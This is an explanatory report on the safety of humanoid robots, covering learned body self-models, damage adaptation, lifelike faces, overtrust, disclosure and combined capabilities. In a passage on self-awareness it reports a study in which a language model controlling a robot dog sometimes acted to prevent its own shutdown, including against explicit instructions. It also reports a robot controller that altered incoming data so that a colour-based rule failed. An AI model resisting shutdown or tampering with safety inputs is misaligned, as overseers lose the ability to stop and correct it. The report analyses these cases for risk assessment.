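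Five calibrated cameras are impractical in most homes. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) uses one ordinary camera instead. Its network infers the robot's three-dimensional body from flat images. During training, it predicts what the camera should see in each pose and learns from the difference between the prediction and the actual image. The team collected 12,000 images, each only 100 by 100 pixels, of a four-joint arm. The arm then traced a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had given it. After the researchers replaced one part with a bent version, retraining on new images restored the model's accuracy.

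Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* compares this to a person looking in a mirror and says the robot needed "just a short video clip". The comparison gives a fair idea of the method, but the arm was in front of a fixed camera a metre away, and 12,000 images is more than "a short video clip" suggests.

### Clutter, noise and more joints

The software found the single-camera arm by its colours, black and blue, against a plain background. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested a similar arm with leaves, pigeons or an ordinary laboratory behind it. They scored each outline the software drew by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. The colour method scored between 15% and 25%. A network trained to recognise the robot, with help from its motion, scored between 67% and 71%.

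They also added blur and two kinds of visual noise to the images, which raised the error in the predicted body three- to fivefold. At three times the normal error, the model would probably do worse than a program that looked up the most similar pose in the training images. Filtering the images brought the error almost back to normal, partly because the researchers had added the noise themselves and could match the filter to it. A robot in a steamy kitchen would first have to work out what was wrong with its view.

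Most of these robots also have far fewer joints than a humanoid. If each joint can take 21 positions, one every 9° as in Hu and colleagues' data collection, four joints have 194,481 combinations and 30 joints have about 5 × 10³⁹. Their network learned from 10,000 images, about 5% of the four-joint total, but no robot could collect 5% of the 30-joint total. Bongard, by then an outside commentator on Lipson's work, asked in Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself* whether robots with more than about a dozen moving parts could still build a good model of themselves. Lipson made a similar concession to Quanta about humanoids and the AI of the time.

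One answer is to learn a few exact quantities about each joint. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, estimate the line in space around which each joint turns. When only one joint moves, the hand's path depends on that joint alone, so the software can estimate each line separately and then combine the results in a formula like the one for the two-joint arm. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of joints. Chen and Tan used the method on a simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints and a real arm with six.

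On the real arm, the learned model predicted the position of the hand with a median error of 6.4 mm over 15 poses, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated model based on the manufacturer's design. It was more accurate in 13 of the 15 poses. But when the arm reached without feedback for the 12 targets it could reach with both models, the median miss was 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the conventional one. Feedback from external markers about the hand's final position reduced the learned model's error from 6.2 to 4.3 mm over its own set of targets. The test used only one arm and too few targets to establish which model is better.

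Chen and Tan compared two models of a simulated arm that produced almost equally good images of it, but one misplaced the hand by 2.5 mm on average and the other by 34.2 mm. A robot that tested its self-model only by comparing images could therefore miss an error of more than 3 cm in the position of its hand. To catch such an error, it needs an independent measurement, such as touching a point whose position is known.

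### What accurate body knowledge does for people nearby

Every robot that plans its movements has some model of its body, so a learned model should be compared with one built by engineers. On a new, undamaged robot, the choice between them makes little difference to a bystander. Chen and Tan's two median prediction errors differ by 5.3 mm, which is less than 2% of a 30 cm clearance. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in about 3 milliseconds.

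A learned model helps more when the body has changed. Chen and colleagues' plastic stick represents any tool a robot might hold. Until the software updates its model, a robot holding a broom will not account for the handle and could hit someone in the head with it. The opposite error, modelling limbs that the robot does not have, is less dangerous. A robot with that fault would hurt nobody, but it would waste time on detours around collisions that could not happen. Lipson reports in *Automaton, Know Thyself* that his starfish-shaped robot developed such a "phantom limb".

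A wrong body model can also cause a robot that detects contact through its joint torques to register a push that nobody gave or miss a real one. Constant relearning could create a subtler problem, because if someone leaned on the arm, the software might treat the extra load as a change in the robot's body and compensate by pushing back. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and the experiments did not test it.

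Even with a perfect self-model, a robot must also know where a person is to avoid hitting them. In the planning tests, the obstacle was a motionless block at a known position, and finding a path took 7.4 seconds on average. The learned model would need a much faster planner before it could help a robot avoid a walking toddler.

Learning a body model through random movements can also be hazardous. The movements are hard for bystanders to predict, and a standing humanoid making them would fall over. A manufacturer can do the first round of learning behind a fence, but relearning after damage is harder to confine because the robot may be damaged in the owner's home.

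### When a damaged robot keeps working

The developers present recovery from damage as a benefit, and it often is. In Columbia Engineering's 2025 account, Yuhang Hu imagines a household robot that bends its arm on the furniture, "adjusts how it moves, and keeps working". A damaged factory robot could likewise keep welding without halting production.

Stopping may be better for people nearby than adapting to the damage. A camera can measure a bent arm's shape but not its remaining strength. The software could learn exactly where the arm will put a pan of hot water, and the arm could still snap after carrying several pans. Adapting also removes the clumsiness that would have warned the owner that something was wrong.

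Some invented numbers show how this could raise the total risk. Suppose an intact robot poses one unit of risk per hour and a damaged one poses 20, which relearning reduces to 5. A robot without a self-model works damaged for one hour before its owner notices and has it repaired, then works intact for another 99, for a total of 20 + 99 = 119 units. The adaptive robot works damaged for all 100 hours, for a total of 500. Its total is more than four times as high, even though relearning cut the risk of each damaged hour by three quarters. For the totals to be equal, relearning would have to reduce the damaged robot's hourly risk to about 20% more than an intact robot's.

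Recovery also makes a robot harder to stop by damaging it. The 2006 robot could still walk after losing part of a leg. Chen and colleagues simulated a fault by unplugging a motor, which a frightened bystander might also try. For now, this concern is limited because a robot that needs eight minutes and five cameras to adapt will not do so during a struggle.

That may not last. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robotic wrist that adapts to cuts and burns in under a minute. It relearns how its bending relates to the forces on it, so it can still follow the outline of an object by feel. It can adapt this quickly because the team had already trained the software on several hours of data from damaged and undamaged parts, and because the material's repeating lattice limits the ways it can fail.

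Avtges and colleagues also distinguish self-modelling from methods that search directly for movements that still work, without first identifying the damage. A robot can therefore keep going after damage without a self-model, and banning self-models would not prevent this. Cutting the power stops either kind of robot, although a humanoid will then fall.

Detecting damage and working around it are separate functions, and a manufacturer can include one without the other. A robot arm could stop and call for repair when it detects a mismatch of 16 cm where 4 cm is normal. Columbia Engineering's 2022 account says that a factory robot could "compensate or call for assistance". A humanoid may need some of both functions, because it has to put down what it is carrying and get to the floor without falling on anyone. It could relearn enough to do that and then refuse further work until a technician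 had inspected it. This would keep most of the safety benefit but lose the uninterrupted service that the developers promise.

The experiments described here measured distances, images, forces and completed tasks, with blocks, balls and other objects around the robot. None measured either effect on people's safety. The results support the claim that a self-model can predict a robot's body and track changes in it. Whether fewer people would get hurt depends on what the robot does after it detects a change.

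### Four things called self-awareness

Researchers and journalists use "self-awareness" for at least four different things, and a robot or an animal can have one without the others.

A *body model* predicts where the body is and how it will move. Every robot in these experiments has one, and researchers can measure its accuracy in millimetres.

*Mirror self-recognition* means treating a reflection as oneself. In the usual test, a researcher marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and touch the mark. Hu, Lin and Lipson list humans, chimpanzees and orangutans among the few species that recognise themselves, while most primates go on treating the reflection as another animal. Despite the mirror analogy, their robot did nothing comparable, because the researchers used a colour filter to pick out the robot in each image, so the network never had to work out which object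 in view was itself.

A language model's knowledge of its own situation includes facts such as that it is software, that somebody may be testing it, or that its output moves a robot. A chatbot with no body can make correct statements of this kind, and a robot arm can have an excellent body model without representing any of these facts.

A robot has *conscious experience* if being that robot feels like something. Babies feel hunger and pain long before they recognise themselves in a mirror, at about 18 months, so experience does not seem to require mirror self-recognition. An accurate body model does not establish that a robot has experience, and neither does the pressure score labelled "pain" in some robotic skins. People may believe that a robot feels something whatever its software contains.

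Lipson rejects such a sharp division. In Columbia Engineering's 2022 account, he calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he adds that what his team demonstrated is "trivial compared to that of humans". He told Quanta that a system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree, depending on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. On this view, predicting where one's hand will be in a second and wondering about one's future are the same activity over different spans of time. The definition is useful because it lets anyone measure self-awareness.

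Lipson anticipates the main objection, that philosophers may say this is not what they mean by self-awareness, and they would have a good case. His benchmark is the body model that an engineer writes by hand, so a factory arm with an accurate handwritten model should count as self-aware too, and few people would say that of a welding robot. He could answer that the robot has to learn the model for itself, but then the claim is about learning as well as simulation. He has also said that a model bridge with vibration sensors has a self-image "in a primitive sense", because it can detect its own weakened joints. A critic could argue from this example that the term has become too broad to be informative about minds. Lipson calls it "completely a leap of faith" that this line of work will lead to human-level cognition.

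His group has taken a small step from modelling bodies towards modelling behaviour. He and Juan Zagal built a robot with one controller that chased blue dots and avoided red ones, and a second that modelled how the first behaved. When the researchers reversed the rewards, the second controller altered the incoming data so that red dots registered as blue. The robot adapted after four to ten physical trials, whereas older methods took thousands. But a safety rule that depended on detecting red would have stopped working once the data was altered, even though nobody had changed the rule.

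Kwiatkowski and Lipson warned in 2019 that self-awareness "implies some loss of control". The damage experiments support this warning if it means that an adaptive robot may move in ways its designers did not plan, which a robot can do without an inner life. The phrase could also suggest a machine that resists its owners because it has a sense of self, but a body model is not evidence of that.

The nearest evidence for resistance comes from a different kind of system, a language model controlling a robot dog. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. Ambiguous instructions probably explain part of this behaviour. A model that has a job to finish, and no clear instruction that a shutdown takes priority, may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to the job. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown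 made the behaviour less common, but it still occurred in simulated trials with those instructions, so ambiguity may not explain all of it.

Neither explanation requires a learned body model. The language model received camera images and issued movement commands without needing a representation of where the dog's legs were. Removing a robot's self-model would therefore not prevent this behaviour, and a welding arm would not start behaving this way if it were given one.

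## Expressive faces, warm skin and other lifelike features

Lifelike features, such as a face that can smile, hold someone's gaze and move its lips in time with speech, attract much of the attention humanoids get. They do not make a robot stronger, faster or more skilful, so any added danger depends almost entirely on how people respond to them.

### How a robot smiles on time

An expressive robot face is a soft mask, usually silicone, with small motors behind it. Each motor moves one part of the mask, but the skin stretches, so lifting a corner of the mouth also drags the cheek. This makes the effect of a motor command harder to calculate than it is for a rigid arm.

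*Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), by Yuhang Hu and colleagues at Columbia University, describes Emo, a robot face with 26 degrees of freedom. Emo uses a learned model that takes a desired expression and returns the motor commands that should produce it. A robot arm's self-model usually works in the opposite direction, predicting the arm's position from its joint angles. According to Columbia Engineering, Emo learned this by making random faces in front of a camera.

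A second network predicts the other person's expression. Hu's *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* shows that it learns from *landmarks*, points on the face such as the corners of the mouth, and uses their current positions to predict where they are about to move. The first model then turns the predicted expression into motor commands. Emo can predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before it happens, which gives its motors time to form a smile as the person smiles. If a robot waits to see the smile before copying it, the delay looks insincere.

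Hettinga, in *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile*, reports that the team used nearly 800 training videos and that Emo matched people's expressions in time in more than 70% of cases. According to the Emo paper's abstract, smiling in unison requires correctly inferring the person's emotional state. But the published network only takes positions on a face as input and produces positions on a face as output, so it would probably return an embarrassed smile as readily as a happy one.

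### Lips that match the words

The same laboratory has since worked on speech. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, describe a face with ten degrees of freedom around the mouth: four for the corners of the lips, three for the upper lip, two for the lower lip and one for the jaw. Many older faces use cables, which can only pull. The new face uses linkages that can also push, so the lips can pout for a "w" and close fully for a "b" or "p".

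The robot prepares a sentence in four steps:

1. A speech program turns the text into sound.
2. A video program generates pictures of the robot's face saying the sentence.
3. A neural network compresses each picture into 16 numbers that describe the shape of the mouth.
4. Another network turns those numbers, together with the latest motor commands, into the next movements.

The team trained the system on 20,000 frames of the robot moving its own mouth. To test it, they filmed the robot speaking three sentences and measured how much its mouth shapes differed from those in the generated pictures. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

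| Method | Error over three sentences |
|---|---|
| Learned lip movements | 0.012–0.014 |
| The same comparison with a shift of 1/30 of a second | 0.049–0.056 |
| Mouth shapes picked at random from the recordings | 0.54–0.58 |
| Jaw that opens wider for louder sound | 0.63–0.83 |

The traditional method, which moves the jaw according to loudness, did worse than random mouth shapes. A timing shift of a thirtieth of a second roughly quadrupled the error. The error in ten languages not used in training stayed within the range for English.

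These numbers come from the team's own network, so a survey of viewers is a useful check. In the survey, 62.5% of responses favoured the new method over two older ones, compared with the roughly 33% expected from guessing if people chose among all three. That is a clear preference, but many viewers were unconvinced, and Hu and colleagues describe the robot as far from natural. For example, people start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound, and the team has not yet trained the system on recordings that would teach it to do the same.

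### Warm skin and a humanlike walk

In late January 2026 the Shanghai company DroidUp unveiled a humanoid called Moya, according to eWeek's *China Unveils World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’ Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026). Its skin stays at 32 to 36 °C, about as warm as a person's, and covers soft padding that imitates fat and muscle. New Atlas' *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm* adds that a camera behind the eyes lets Moya respond to the person in front of it with small facial movements. The company expects to sell Moya for around $173,000, mainly to healthcare and education facilities.

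DroidUp also claims 92% "human-like walking accuracy", but without a definition that number is hard to interpret. It might measure how closely the robot's knee angles match a person's, for instance, and a buyer couldn't judge from that whether the robot stays upright when a child runs into it.

It is easy to mistake a lifelike feature for a capability that often accompanies it in people.

| Feature | What a person notices | What the robot may still be unable to do |
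|---|---|---|
| Heated skin | A warm hand | Detect that a mug is scalding |
| Smile | A friendly expression | Recognise that someone is frightened |
| Moving lips | Natural speech | Understand the reply |
| Eye contact | Attention | Detect a toddler at its feet |
| Humanlike gait | Graceful steps | Recover from a push |

A robot with heated skin can't necessarily sense the temperature of the things it touches. The heater needs a thermostat, but one that measures the robot's own skin cannot detect how hot a cup of tea is before the robot hands it over. Another robot that uses an infrared camera to find people in the dark might also mistake Moya for a person because of its warmth.

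Showing expressions and reading them are separate capabilities. A painted smile can make a robot look friendly without helping it read anyone's face. Emo can both show and read expressions, but if engineers removed its mask and kept its cameras and software, it would look like a box and could still track a person's expressions. Reading expressions could help a robot stop when someone looks alarmed, or help its manufacturer record a customer's moods.

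### What changes when the face comes off

Replacing a humanoid's expressive face with a blank cover barely changes what the robot can physically do, as the with-and-without comparison showed for a painted face. Lifelike features add only small physical risks. An extra kilogram of motors in the head of a 1.7-metre robot adds about 17 joules, or 3%, to the energy of a fall, and heated skin could overheat, as an electric blanket can.

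People's behaviour can still make a large difference. Suppose a care robot brings the wrong pill once in 1,000 rounds. If a nurse checks 95% of the rounds, the wrong pill reaches a patient once in 20,000. If the robot's reassuring manner leads the nurse to check only 80%, this happens once in 5,000 rounds, four times as often, even though the robot's error rate is unchanged. These numbers are invented, and experiments would be needed to show whether a face has such an effect.

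### Trusting a robot too much

The best-known experiment on overtrust used a robot with no humanlike face. Paul Robinette and colleagues reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles; with others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

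The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing its lit-up arms towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. According to the institute, all of them followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. When it also made obvious mistakes during the emergency, people began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

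This is strong evidence that a label, lights and an alarm can be enough for overtrust, but it doesn't show that a face makes overtrust worse, because no version of the robot had one. The volunteers may also have assumed that no university would let them come to harm. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025), a review, describes a study in which people obeyed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment. Still, Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, had not changed his mind eight years later. He says in the summary of a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to rely on robots in evacuations when they should not.

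People are less forgiving of a robot's mistakes when there is no apparent emergency. The institute mentions simulation studies without a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026) tested non-humanoid robots in a real setting and found that errors reduced trust, however polite the robot was. Perhaps people judge a robot by its record when they have time to think, and otherwise follow whatever seems to be in charge.

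In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) isolated the effect of a robot's face by keeping the robot silent and changing only its facial features. They used Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask from behind, and made eight faces by varying eye size (large or small), eye shape (round or narrow) and eyebrow thickness (thick or thin). Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield rated all eight faces and played an investment game with each. In the game, a player hands over some tokens, the experimenters multiply them, and the partner decides how many to give back, so the number of tokens handed over is a measure of trust. To encourage players to take the game seriously, the researchers offered them a chance to win a £25 voucher.

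Faces with round eyes scored an average of 4.31 on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, compared with 3.75 for narrow eyes. This is a medium-sized effect, about half of the typical spread between people's ratings. In a game, participants also risked significantly more tokens on the round-eyed faces. Larger eyes did not increase trust, and some participants called them "alien". The most trusted face had small round eyes. *Botson* (2026), a paper about a low-cost social robot, therefore overstates this experiment's findings when it cites them as evidence that exaggerated, baby-like features earn more trust.

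The experiment shows that eye shape can affect a first impression and a small bet, but not that the effect would last through a week of living with the robot. The players never learned how many tokens each face gave back, so they couldn't judge the faces on performance.

Evidence about humanlike appearance in general is contradictory. In *Calm beats cute* (2026), a study of companion robots, people who found a robot more humanlike also found it much more trustworthy (β = 0.583). But someone who likes a robot may rate it highly on both scales, whatever it looks like. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (2026) varied the appearance of AI medical advisers, which were not robots, and found a very large effect on trust. Appearance accounted for about 90% of the variation that other measured factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.902). Each participant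 saw all the versions, so many could probably guess what the researchers were comparing.

Other work finds little or no effect on trust. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), people watched human and robotic hands point at things. They rated the human hand as more humanlike, but this did not predict their trust once the researchers controlled for the hands' other perceived qualities. Two reviews also disagree. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) found four articles, all reporting that humanlike traits raise patients' trust, while *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) found mixed results in controlled experiments, several of them null. The second review is stronger evidence on whether appearance causes trust, because it singles out studies that varied the humanlike cues. Overall, a face probably raises initial trust in some situations, but nobody can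 yet predict by how much for a particular robot.

### Standing closer

A friendly face could draw people nearer, where a falling robot or a moving arm is more likely to hit them. A 1.7-metre robot that topples can hit someone standing one metre away but not someone two metres away. An arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.6 seconds to cover 60 cm, which gives an alert adult some chance to step back. It covers 20 cm in 0.2 seconds, before most people would have started to move.

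The trust experiments are of little use for estimating this effect. Barrow and Moore's participants sat at a desk in front of a head with no arms or legs. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on unsettling robots, includes studies in which people saw only still pictures, which gave them no reason to keep a safe distance.

A lifelike face may also drive people away. The *uncanny valley* is the idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until they look almost human and suddenly seem eerie. One commentator compared Moya to a "living ghost". Someone who finds a robot creepy is likely to stay out of its reach, which lowers the risk of being hit. In a care home, though, a frightened resident could struggle with a robot helping her out of bed.

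A robot's appearance can also increase exposure by leading people to give it more jobs. *Botson* cites a study in which people were willing to use distinctly feminine robots for a wider range of tasks than more masculine ones. DroidUp lets buyers choose Moya's gender characteristics, so a customer might use one version more than another even though their motors are identical.

### Telling it secrets

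People sometimes tell a robot things they would not want its manufacturer or an intruder to hear. If a humanlike body encouraged them to say more, it would increase the privacy risk from the robot's microphones and network link.

*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an effect in three experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Everyone answered personal questions from a person, a small humanoid called NAO and a Google smart speaker with no face or body. A hidden operator controlled the machines, which followed a script. Software sorted the answers by topic, and the mix of topics did not differ significantly between the three listeners.

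This null result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose the questions, which would have kept the topics similar whoever was listening, and the analysis compared the topics of the answers, not how damaging they would be if they leaked. Of the 24 answers complaining about lecturers' feedback, 10 went to the person, 11 to the speaker and only 3 to the robot. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.093), and if it is real, the robot's body made students less forthcoming.

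Chiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tell machines less than they tell other people in a single session, but open up more when they meet the same robot repeatedly. People who feel lonely, stressed or low also tend to disclose more to robots. A household robot meets the same people every day, so they may tell it more than one-off laboratory sessions suggest.

A robot's reactions may matter more than its looks. Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, used the same Furhat head for everyone and varied how it responded. It asked nine increasingly personal questions, ending with whose death in the family the participant would find most disturbing. For one group, it only asked the questions. For a second, it also reacted with phrases such as "oh no". For a third, it also followed these reactions with a short reply, generated by a language model, that reflected back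 what the person had said.

According to the abstract, the third group disclosed the most. However, the analysis covered 60 people, 20 per group, and found no statistically significant differences in disclosure between groups, only a weak upward trend. The robot's reactions also included facial expressions and gestures, so the study cannot separate the effect of its words from that of its face. Participants did see the robot that replied as a better listener, which might encourage them to confide in it later.

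### Being persuaded

A persuasive robot could talk someone into skipping a pill or opening the door to a stranger, but the persuasion might come from its argument rather than its face. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), a study of students' resistance to a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, distinguishes persuasion through reasons and evidence from persuasion through cues unrelated to the argument, such as liking the speaker or seeing it as an authority. A smile can contribute only to the second kind, since a good argument would work just as well from a plain loudspeaker.

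*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) reports that no study had yet specifically tested whether robots driven by language models get people to change their decisions. It describes an earlier experiment in which a robot called SociBot used scripted messages. In each of five tasks, participants chose which of three charities should receive one euro, the robot tried to change their minds, and the researchers counted the switches. Counting switches measures persuasion well because it records what people do. To isolate the effect of the face, researchers would have to compare SociBot with a blank-covered robot that gives the same messages in the same voice. Even then, switching a one-euro donation costs the participant nothing, so the result would be weak evidence of whether a robot could change someone's decisions about medicine or savings.

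### Attachment and the belief that a robot feels

Emotional dependence is the route to harm with the least direct evidence. Hu and colleagues warn that emotional connections with robots could grow at the expense of normal social relationships, and that people could exploit the technology to win the trust of children and the elderly. They consider overtrust and manipulation especially serious risks for children, older adults and people with cognitive decline. Hu and colleagues build the faces themselves, but their experiments measured lip movements and viewers' preferences, not attachment. Lipson, who leads the laboratory, says in Columbia Engineering's account of the work that "we have to go slowly and carefully".

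Attachment could also lead to physical harm. An owner who is fond of a robot might put off reporting a fault because the repair would erase its memory, and so spend longer around a faulty machine. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

People may also come to believe that a robot understands or feels more than it does. Tran and colleagues' robot timed its "mm-hmm" by the sound of the person's voice. The software looked for a pause of 0.8 seconds after at least 1.5 seconds of speech, and left at least three seconds between reactions. A separate language model judged whether the words were positive, negative or neutral. A parent who told such a robot about a child's nut allergy might take a well-timed nod as proof that it would keep peanuts away from the child, but the nod doesn't show that the warning reached the software that plans the robot's actions.

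Psychologists distinguish between believing that a machine can plan and believing that it can feel. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) review an experiment in which people found a robot more unnerving when they could see its humanlike face than when they could see only its mechanical parts. This was because the face made them more inclined to think that the robot could feel. A later analysis of many such studies found that appearance often had a stronger effect than descriptions of the machine's feelings.

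Jang and colleagues tested how an AI counsellor's appearance and words work together. In an online session, 193 university students talked to a counsellor that looked either humanlike or machinelike and was scripted to reveal nothing, a little or a lot about its supposed feelings. The humanlike look had no overall effect on trust or intimacy. But when the counsellor looked like a machine, intimacy was highest after a little self-disclosure and fell after a lot. When it looked human, the students' evaluations generally rose the more it revealed.

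A humanlike face may therefore have little effect by itself but still make a robot's emotional claims more acceptable. The counsellor was a picture on a screen in one short session, so the result needs repeating with a physical robot. If it holds, a manufacturer could reduce the effect by stopping the robot from claiming to have feelings, without changing its face. Visible winces from robots with pressure-sensing skin, and news stories about self-aware machines, may also encourage the mistaken belief that robots have feelings.

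### The voice and the body

A robot's face usually comes with a voice and a body, and either could cause an effect that people attribute to the face. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026) cites several studies in which adding a voice, without a face, to a text-only system made people trust it more and see it as more human. A smart speaker may therefore already have some of the influence that people fear from a humanoid.

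Physical presence may matter as well. *Botson* describes an experiment in which people preferred playing rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a humanoid with a simple face, to playing with an AI without a body, and were less likely to suspect Pepper of cheating. Pepper has both a body and a face, so the comparison cannot show which of them reduced suspicion.

### When a face makes a robot safer

A face can also help people avoid harm. If a robot always looks at a mug before reaching for it, someone whose hand is next to the mug gets a warning. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that people understand speech better when they can see the speaker's lips, and that in noisy places they spend about 50 to 55% of the time looking at the mouth. Accurate lip movements might help someone in a loud kitchen understand "step back, this is hot".

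A robot's gaze may be a poor warning of its next movement. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* (2025) cites experiments in which a human's gaze helped people predict what would happen next, but a robot's gaze did not. People may learn to read a particular robot's gaze with practice if it reliably matches the robot's next movement. If the eyes also wander to make the robot more charming, people would learn to ignore them. A light on the arm that is about to move could give the same warning without suggesting that the robot has feelings.

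A robot's gaze can also mislead people about what it detects. Moya's camera is behind its eyes, so its gaze gives some indication of what the camera covers. If a robot has decorative eyes and a camera in its chest, someone who makes eye contact may wrongly assume that the robot has detected her.

An obviously mechanical look can mislead too, so removing the face doesn't solve this problem. Robinette's volunteers trusted a machine with a sign on its side. The child-sized Unitree G1, with its blank visor, may look like a toy, but its kicks have hurt people. A plain plastic head may hide a microphone and a live connection to a remote operator, and people may be less guarded around it than around a face that seems to watch them.

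A robot's poor performance can correct some of these impressions. Chaona Chen, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, says in Hettinga's article that a first meeting with a social robot often lets people down, because it can do less than they expected. This correction would be weaker if the robot worked well on most days and failed rarely but badly.

### Where appearance matters

Appearance matters most when people have to be within a robot's reach and cannot easily check its abilities. Young children, for example, may read a smile as an invitation to play, and they are less able to judge whether a robot has noticed them. However, a child can also come too close to a robot without a smiling face. The humanoid that kicked a boy in Xinjiang was probably a G1, which does not have one.

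Lifelike features can also mislead people with dementia. A notice identifying the robot as a machine helps someone who can read it and remember it an hour later, but someone who can't is left to judge the robot by its warm hand and steady gaze. A resident who mistakes the robot for her daughter might follow it down a staircase or hand it her bank card.

The benefits may also be greatest in care work. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior* (2026), older adults gave a robot with a happy face an average acceptance score of 4.45, compared with 4.12 for an unhappy one. The difference was only a third of a point, but the effect was large by the usual standards (η² = 0.22) because most participants shifted in the same direction. The happy face improved rapport in one of two styles of interaction and made no significant difference in the other. Acceptance is valuable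 if it leads a patient to let a robot help her to the bathroom before she falls, but harmful if the robot is likely to drop her. A care home should therefore establish how reliably a robot lifts before it considers the robot's face.

The main experiments include few of the people researchers worry about most. Barrow and Moore's participants averaged 25 years old, Jang and colleagues tested university students, and 46 of Tran and colleagues' 65 participants were between 18 and 24. A student who knows that a robot counsellor is a prototype may react quite differently from a lonely 85-year-old who meets the same robot every morning. DroidUp intends Moya for healthcare and education, but no one yet has good data on how patients and pupils respond to it.

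A lifelike face has almost no effect on risk in a fenced factory cell, because there is normally nobody inside the fence for it to influence. A technician who enters for repairs should follow the same lock-out procedure whether the robot has a smiling face or a metal plate. A face also matters little in a warehouse where trained staff keep to marked lanes, though it could make a new employee careless.

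Rules specifically about humanlike design are at an early stage, though Xinhua reports that China's planned national standards for humanoids include requirements for ethical design.

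## How capabilities combine and how a whole robot is assessed

The risk from one capability usually depends on the robot's other capabilities and on how the robot is used. Strong arms are more dangerous without supervision, skilful hands add more risk if the software can plan, and a persuasive face adds more risk if the robot is alone with someone who is easy to mislead. An assessor therefore has to judge the whole robot in the place where it will work.

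### Why the risks do not simply add up

Suppose a robot's arm pins someone against a worktop, and the person will be seriously injured unless they push the arm away or somebody stops the robot in time. Suppose people fail to push away a weak arm 20% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and that the robot isn't stopped in time in 10% of cases with a supervisor and 80% without one. If the two kinds of failure are independent, multiplying their rates gives the share of pinned people who are seriously injured. With a supervisor, it is 2% for the weak arm and 9% for the strong one. Without a supervisor, it is 16% and 72%.

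The stronger arm therefore adds 7 percentage points under supervision and 56 without it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, because as long as one way out remains, it makes up for the loss of the other. Comparing a robot with and without the same capability can produce very different results, depending on what else the robot has.

Hands and planning software depend on each other even more. A robot with skilled hands that replays stored movements can open a medicine bottle only where the programmer expected one, and a robot that can plan but has no hands can knock the bottle over but not open it. A robot with both can find the medicine, open it and give it to a child. Adding planning can also change a robot's abilities abruptly, as with Pigey, whose added planning layer handled the vague requests that π0.5 could not.

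If a robot with a persuasive face or voice also has a network link, a stranger could choose what it says to a lonely or confused person. The evidence for this combined risk is indirect, since it comes from separate studies of trust in robots and of people taking control of them.

Some combinations lower the risk. Touch-sensing skin is more valuable on a strong arm than on a weak one, because a strong arm does more harm while it keeps pressing. Other combinations undermine a safeguard. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a safety filter that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly. A bolted-down arm can usually tolerate an abrupt halt, but a humanoid can fall over.

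### What each capability adds

The table applies the with-and-without comparison to each capability. A dash means no clear direct effect. The last column rates the evidence about harm to people, which is often weaker than the evidence that the capability works.

| Capability | Severity | Probability of a hazardous event | Exposure | Chance of avoiding harm | Range of harmful acts | What it can reduce | Evidence |
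|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and strength | Higher | – | – | Lower | Slightly wider | Drops of heavy loads | Strong on forces, weak on minor injuries |
| Balancing on two legs | Adds a falling body | Higher | Higher, as the robot reaches more places | Lower, as cutting the power causes a fall | Wider | Little, compared with wheels | Strong on fall energy, weak on how often robots fall |
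| Touch sensing | Lower after the first blow | Lower for drops | Higher, if the robot starts lifting people | Higher | Wider | Clamping, crushed objects | Moderate, from laboratory tests |
| Heat sensing | Lower for burns | Lower in the dark | – | – | Adds tracking people at night | Scalds, treading on sleepers | Weak for robots |
| Dexterous hands | Higher with tools | Adds pinches and drops | Higher, through more jobs | – | Much wider | Hazards that people leave lying around | Good on task success, weak on accidents |
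| Planning without a person | – | Depends on who did the job before | Higher, through longer hours | Lower | Much wider | Lapses of attention | Moderate, from simulations and small physical tests |
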